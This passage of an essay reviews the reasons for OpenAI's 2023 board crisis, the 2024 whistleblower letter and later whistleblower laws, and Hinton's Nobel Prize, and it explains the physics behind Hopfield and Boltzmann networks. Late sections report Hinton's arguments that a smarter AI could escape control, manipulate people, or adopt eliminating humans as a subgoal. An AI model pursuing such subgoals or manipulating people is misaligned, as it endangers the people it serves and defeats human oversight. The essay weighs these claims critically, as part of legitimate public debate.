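In his interview with Amodei, Klein said that the OpenAI board had not dismissed Altman over safety. The New Yorker's investigation mostly supports him on the immediate cause. Sutskever had gathered about 70 pages of internal messages to show that Altman should not run the company, and they describe a pattern of alleged deception with no single decisive incident. Board member Tasha McCauley learned of the India test when an employee took her aside after a meeting. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it.

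That example shows why honesty and safety are hard to separate here. Some of the alleged deceptions concerned safety requirements, and a board cannot oversee safety if the chief executive does not tell it when someone skips a review. Sutskever concluded that Altman's conduct did not create the right conditions for building a safe AGI. At least some of the directors thought that AGI made Altman's candour more important than another executive's. The board was not reacting to a dangerous model, as many people assumed in 2023.

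Witnesses repeated parts of this under oath in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. McCauley testified that the board had real doubts about whether it could trust what Altman said, according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it was not deciding whether Altman had been honest with Murati.

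### Objections to the letter

Newton's Platformer column, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, came out on the same day as the letter. He thought the allegations were thin. The only specific complaint he found in Roose's report was the one about Bing, which Microsoft denied. He also found that letters of this kind contained little about what safe development would look like in practice. His explanation was that the signatories had agreements forbidding them to say more, and he supported their wish to speak openly.

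Nobody could check that explanation in June 2024, which was convenient for the signatories. It looks more credible now because Hilton, one of the signatories, was describing the India test on the record by 2026. The complaint Newton found thin turned out to be largely true. Newton's point about safe development still holds, because the letter is about who may speak and proposes no safety measures.

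Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, criticized the fourth principle. He agreed that whistleblower protections should exist, but thought this one would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right, which could be dangerous. He said that AI company staff had always been free to discuss p(doom) in public, with their leaders' support, on the understanding that they kept confidential information to themselves. He argued that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if the researchers threatened to break that understanding. He thought a narrower right to discuss risks without disclosing confidential material would have been enough.

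Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that her colleagues had trusted her to be reasonable, so they sought her opinion on ethical concerns before launches even though they knew she might delay or stop one. But she was describing objections made inside a company, so her reply does not really address Achiam's worry about leaks.

Hilton dealt with that more directly, arguing that the public cannot check AI companies' voluntary safety commitments and that an employee who finds a broken one can turn only to the company. OpenAI's contracts for new staff had even put their vested equity at risk if the company fired them for breaching confidentiality, though it had recently withdrawn that term. Saunders and Ziegler defended the fourth principle as a way to get companies to build a reporting process that people would use. On this view, the right to go public is a fallback whose use a company can largely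 avoid by setting up a good process.

The letter's text supports them, since it tells staff to use an adequate process first. But it does not say who decides whether a process is adequate, and a frustrated employee and a company lawyer would probably disagree. Mowshowitz, who is usually harsh on OpenAI, thought that Achiam exaggerated but that the fourth principle still went too far. He preferred to press for the other three and have people who break confidentiality in an emergency accept the consequences, though he thought companies should at least not sue them.

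Leopold Aschenbrenner's case shows why some staff distrusted internal channels. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, in April 2024, officially for leaking information. He says that he sent the board a memo about weak security after a serious incident, that human resources warned him for doing so, and that he was later told the memo was the reason he was fired. This is only his side of the dispute, but if it is accurate, a channel to the board does not protect staff unless the company also promises not to punish them for using it, a promise the letter asked for.

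### Whistleblower rules since 2024

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI reviewed the policy and found that its protections may be voluntary rather than legally binding, and that it is unclear how independent the process is from OpenAI's lawyers and executives.

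Anthropic had also used nondisparagement terms in its severance agreements. One of its founders, Sam McCandlish, said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, assesses whether they state that such agreements cannot block safety reports. By January 2026 only Anthropic had full marks for this. OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

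In July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, alleging that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. Nobody has announced any action on the complaint.

Former employees have become more willing to oppose OpenAI openly. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve of them asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. One, Todor Markov, said that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

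California went furthest towards adopting the letter's principles. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no other law has been broken. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not disclosures to the public, the part of the fourth principle that Achiam most disliked. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

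In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill with support from both parties, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover staff across the country. It would protect good-faith reports of AI risks, make agreements restricting such reports unenforceable, and let employees take retaliation claims to federal court instead of private arbitration. Those who won could receive double back pay and their legal fees. The bill was still before Congress in mid-2026, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

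## Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize, October 2024

Four months after endorsing the June letter, Hinton had a much larger audience for his warnings. On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to him and John Hopfield of Princeton University. The Academy's press release, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), gives the reason as "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The two men shared 11 million Swedish kronor, about $1 million.

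### The Times coverage

The Times ran a news story and an interview. OODA Loop's *Nobel Physics Prize Awarded for Pioneering A.I. Research by 2 Scientists* reproduces a long passage of the news story, which gives about as much space to Hinton's hopes and fears as to the prize. Reporters at the announcement in Stockholm asked him about his work, and he compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, except that machines would now exceed people in intellect instead of strength. He expected better health care and large gains in productivity, but worried about "the threat of these things getting out of control".

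Metz's interview was mostly about science. The excerpts published in *The Godfather of AI* (Metz, 2024) contain 11 questions or remarks from Metz, and the first nine dealt with Hinton's reaction, how the research worked and why it counted as physics. Hinton said a Nobel Prize for computer science would have suited the work better, and that he was dropping a hint. The University of Toronto's *‘Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world* reports that he was in a cheap California hotel room without internet that day, and that at one point he was switching between the Times and the BBC.

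In his tenth question, Metz asked Hinton how he felt about winning for a technology that he now thought would put humanity in serious danger. Hinton replied that people might take him more seriously. Metz asked whether he was referring to his warnings, and Hinton said he was, according to Mind Matters (2024), a website sceptical of claims about machine intelligence.

Metz did not ask what the danger was, how likely it was or when it might come. He recalled in his introduction that Hinton had left Google and warned that AI could one day destroy humanity, but readers had to go back to the paper's 2023 interview for Hinton's argument.

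### What the prize rewarded

Hopfield's network, which he published in 1982, is a kind of memory. Connections of different strengths, called weights, link every unit to every other. Hopfield gave each unit the value 0 or 1, but the arithmetic is simpler with −1 and +1. The energy of the whole network is

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where sᵢ is the value of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j. The sum includes each pair twice, so the half corrects for that. Physicists use essentially the same formula for a magnetic material, in which each atom acts as a tiny magnet and influences its neighbours.

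Storing a pattern means setting each weight to the product of the two values it connects. If three units store the pattern (+1, +1, −1), then w₁₂ = +1, w₁₃ = −1 and w₂₃ = −1, and the pattern has an energy of −3. Damaging the pattern by flipping the second unit gives (+1, −1, −1) and raises the energy to +1.

The network repairs the damage one unit at a time. Each unit adds up the values of the others, multiplied by the weights. It becomes +1 if the total is positive, becomes −1 if it is negative, and doesn't change if it is zero. For the second unit the total is (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) = +2, so it flips back to +1 and the energy falls to −3. In the damaged pattern, the other two units have totals of zero, so they don't change. The network finds a nearby low point in energy, which is not always the stored pattern. If two of the three units had been wrong, it would have settled on the opposite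 of the stored pattern, which also has an energy of −3.

Hopfield's network had 30 units and 435 connections. He also tried 100 units, but that was too much for his computer. Davour (2024) points out in *They used physics to find patterns in information* that large language models can have more than a trillion adjustable numbers.

Between 1983 and 1985, Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and other colleagues made the settling random. In their Boltzmann machine, units usually change in ways that lower the network's energy, but sometimes in ways that raise it. In the long run, the probability of any state is proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is the state's energy and T is an artificial temperature. If the three-unit network above ran this way with T = 1, the stored pattern and its opposite would each turn up about 47% of the time, and the other six patterns about 5% of the time in total. Raising the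 temperature would make the probabilities more even.

A Boltzmann machine learns its weights from examples. Its visible units hold the examples, while its hidden units help represent their features. Training compares how often two units are active together when the examples are in place with how often they are when the machine runs freely, then adjusts the weight between them to narrow the gap. After enough training, the machine produces new patterns that resemble the examples.

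This was slow, because every adjustment needed two long simulations. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) describes the machine as "initially of limited use". Hinton later developed a faster way to train a version with fewer connections. In 2006 he and his colleagues stacked such machines to give networks with many layers a good starting point. Backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weight accordingly, then completed the training.

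Researchers have since found simpler ways to start. Hinton told Metz that the Boltzmann machine had acted like an enzyme, which gets a reaction over a barrier without being part of the final product. Today's models rely on backpropagation, which he said "has less to do with physics". Some physicists were irked that their prize had gone to machine-learning pioneers, according to Fortune's *AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield win Nobel Prize for physics* (2024).

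Hinton said in October that the committee had also recognised his advocacy for AI safety, as reported in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits” in Nobel Prize acceptance speech*. Neither the official reason for the prize nor the Academy's scientific background mentions his advocacy, though the background ends with a general remark that the effects of deep learning depend on how people use it. At the ceremony the committee's chair, Ellen Moons, spoke of a shared responsibility to use the technology safely and ethically, which is sensible but does not endorse anyone's forecast.

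### What Hinton said about the danger

Just after learning he had won, Hinton compared AI with climate change in *Geoffrey Hinton Interview* (2024), a telephone call with the Nobel Prize website. He said everybody knows that the solution to climate change is to stop burning carbon, but he knew of no similar solution for AI. He thought people had only the next few years to work out whether they could deal with the threat of AI taking over. He wanted governments to force big companies to spend much more on safety research, so that a company like OpenAI could not put it "on the back burner".

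Later that day he held a press conference with his university. The University of Toronto's *In his words* records him urging many of the best young researchers to work on safety, using computing facilities that governments would make large companies provide. It also records him thanking his students but leaves out the remark that got the most attention, "I'm particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman," which Hetzner (2024) quotes in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he’s proud*.

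He meant Sutskever, who had worked with him on a celebrated image-recognition network in 2012. Hinton said Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits". Later revelations about the superalignment team's computing power give that view some support. But it is too simple as an account of the firing, since Sutskever's case against Altman was mainly about honesty, and Sutskever soon regretted his part in it.

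Hinton gave his reasons at greater length in Stockholm on 6 December, in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). His short-term fears were mostly about misuse, including fake videos, cyberattacks and engineered viruses, though he also feared that AI would take jobs and widen the gap between rich and poor. He said that phishing attacks had risen by 1,200% in the previous year, probably largely because of language models, but he gave no source for the figure. He thought it was "crazy" to release the weights of large models, because other people can then retrain them to do harm. Bias worried him less than it worried others because, he said, researchers can freeze a model and measure its bias, whereas people behave differently when they know they are being measured.

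Hinton saw loss of control as the long-term danger. He said that leading researchers almost all agreed that machines would become more intelligent than people, but disagreed about when. He could think of only one good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, and he said that this had taken a lot of evolution to produce.

Hinton argued that people cannot count on building these machines to obey, because programmers write only the rules by which a network learns. The network then takes its structure from data, so nobody fully knows how it will behave. *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man of alarm* (Confino, 2024) collects two further reasons he gave in 2023: copies of a model can instantly share whatever one of them learns, and models trained on Machiavelli and every novel ever written will be good at manipulating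 people.

These are reasons to take the danger seriously, but they don't show how likely it is. The example of the baby is only an analogy, and it differs from AI because people can design and test the systems they hope to control. Hinton said that anyone who was sure AI would take over was as "crazy" as anyone who was sure it would not.

Hinton guessed there was a 50% chance that AI smarter than people would arrive in four to 19 years. A year earlier he had said five to 20 years, so he had only subtracted the year that had passed. The new range runs from the end of 2028 to the end of 2043, and it is too early to check his guess.

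In the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton heads to Stockholm*, Hinton hoped the university could help research whether there is a way to make a superintelligence "not want to take control". He also thought developers should choose training data more carefully, just as a parent would not teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers.

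Hinton devoted his Nobel lecture to Boltzmann machines and gave his warning about AI in his short banquet speech on 10 December. Besides the risks he had already described, he spoke of mass surveillance and of weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. He said there was now evidence that companies driven by short-term profits would not put safety first, but he did not say what the evidence was.

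### Does a Nobel Prize make the warning more credible?

Hinton hoped the prize would make his warnings about AI more credible. Many people who heard them could not judge the technical argument, but he had helped build the technology and knew it well. *With AI warning, Nobel winner joins ranks of laureates* places him among scientists who cautioned the public about their own discoveries. Alexander Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that too small a dose of penicillin could breed resistant bacteria. Fleming was right, but he could point to microbes that had become resistant in the laboratory, while Hinton had no evidence as direct for an AI takeover.

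His co-laureate, Hopfield, said "I share his worries" in his own Nobel interview, quoted in the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*. Hopfield was uneasy about systems that look very powerful when nobody understands why they work.

One participant in a forum discussion, *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?*, gave Hinton's authority less weight, arguing that his concern matters mainly because it refutes people who say that no serious researcher is worried. The participant added that Hinton is hard to dismiss as an entrepreneur promoting his investments, even if he owns Google shares. This assessment seems about right. Hinton's standing is a good reason to hear his argument, but readers still have to judge it on its merits.

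The prize adds little to that argument, because it rewarded work on how networks learn, and forecasting their effects on society is a different skill. Hinton's record as a forecaster is mixed. He was right about neural networks when most of his field thought them a waste of time. But in 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists. He also admitted in Stockholm that he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off, and that he wished he had worried sooner.

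Mind Matters' *Nobel Prize winner warns AI may outsmart humans, But wait…* complained that the prize was an easy story for the press because Hinton's worries "tend to write themselves". This is a fair description of some of the coverage, but less so of Metz's interview.

LeCun objected to the forecast itself. In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that talk of AI as an existential threat was nonsense. He argued that language models lacked lasting memory, real planning and an understanding of the physical world. When Leike resigned from OpenAI that May, LeCun had written that researchers needed some hint of how to design a system smarter than a house cat before worrying about controlling ones much smarter than people. He also argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, and that engineers would choose what their machines pursued.

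LeCun's first argument is much weaker now that AI agents write and run code on their own, although his doubts about physical understanding were narrower than his joke about the cat suggested. His argument about motives is stronger. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have all won the Turing Award, and LeCun disagrees with the other two, so prizes cannot settle the question.

### Hinton's views by 2026

Hinton replies to the argument about motives that a machine could be dangerous without any urge to dominate. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that an AI system mainly tries to achieve whatever goal people give it. It may then work out subgoals of its own, and one could be to get rid of people. Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators at the Capitol that same month, on 16 September.

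In December 2024 Hinton told the BBC that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years, and he still put the risk at 10% to 20% in October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton warns Toast risk is 10-20% for humanity*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the estimate unscientific and wrong. Huang has a large financial interest in AI, but his criticism of the method is fair because Hinton's figure is a personal judgment not based on any calculation. The lack of a calculation does not show that the true risk is lower.

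His proposals have changed more. In 2024 he asked for much more safety research, and in April 2025 he suggested that companies devote about a third of their computing power to it. That August he returned to his example of the baby and its mother and proposed that developers try to give AI something like a maternal instinct, so that it would care about people even after it surpassed them. He did not know how to do this. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

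He has also sounded gloomier about the technology as a whole. According to the University of Toronto, he told The Globe and Mail after winning the prize that AI would do "tremendous good" and that the real question was whether people could keep it safe. By late 2026 he was saying of AI, in a remark TechRadar used as a title, *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’*.

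In November Hinton told Channel 4 News that an AI "Chernobyl" was coming (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). Amodei had hoped in 2024 that a frightening test result would be enough to make governments act. Hinton was pleased that Anthropic was warning about its own technology, but he now expected a disaster.
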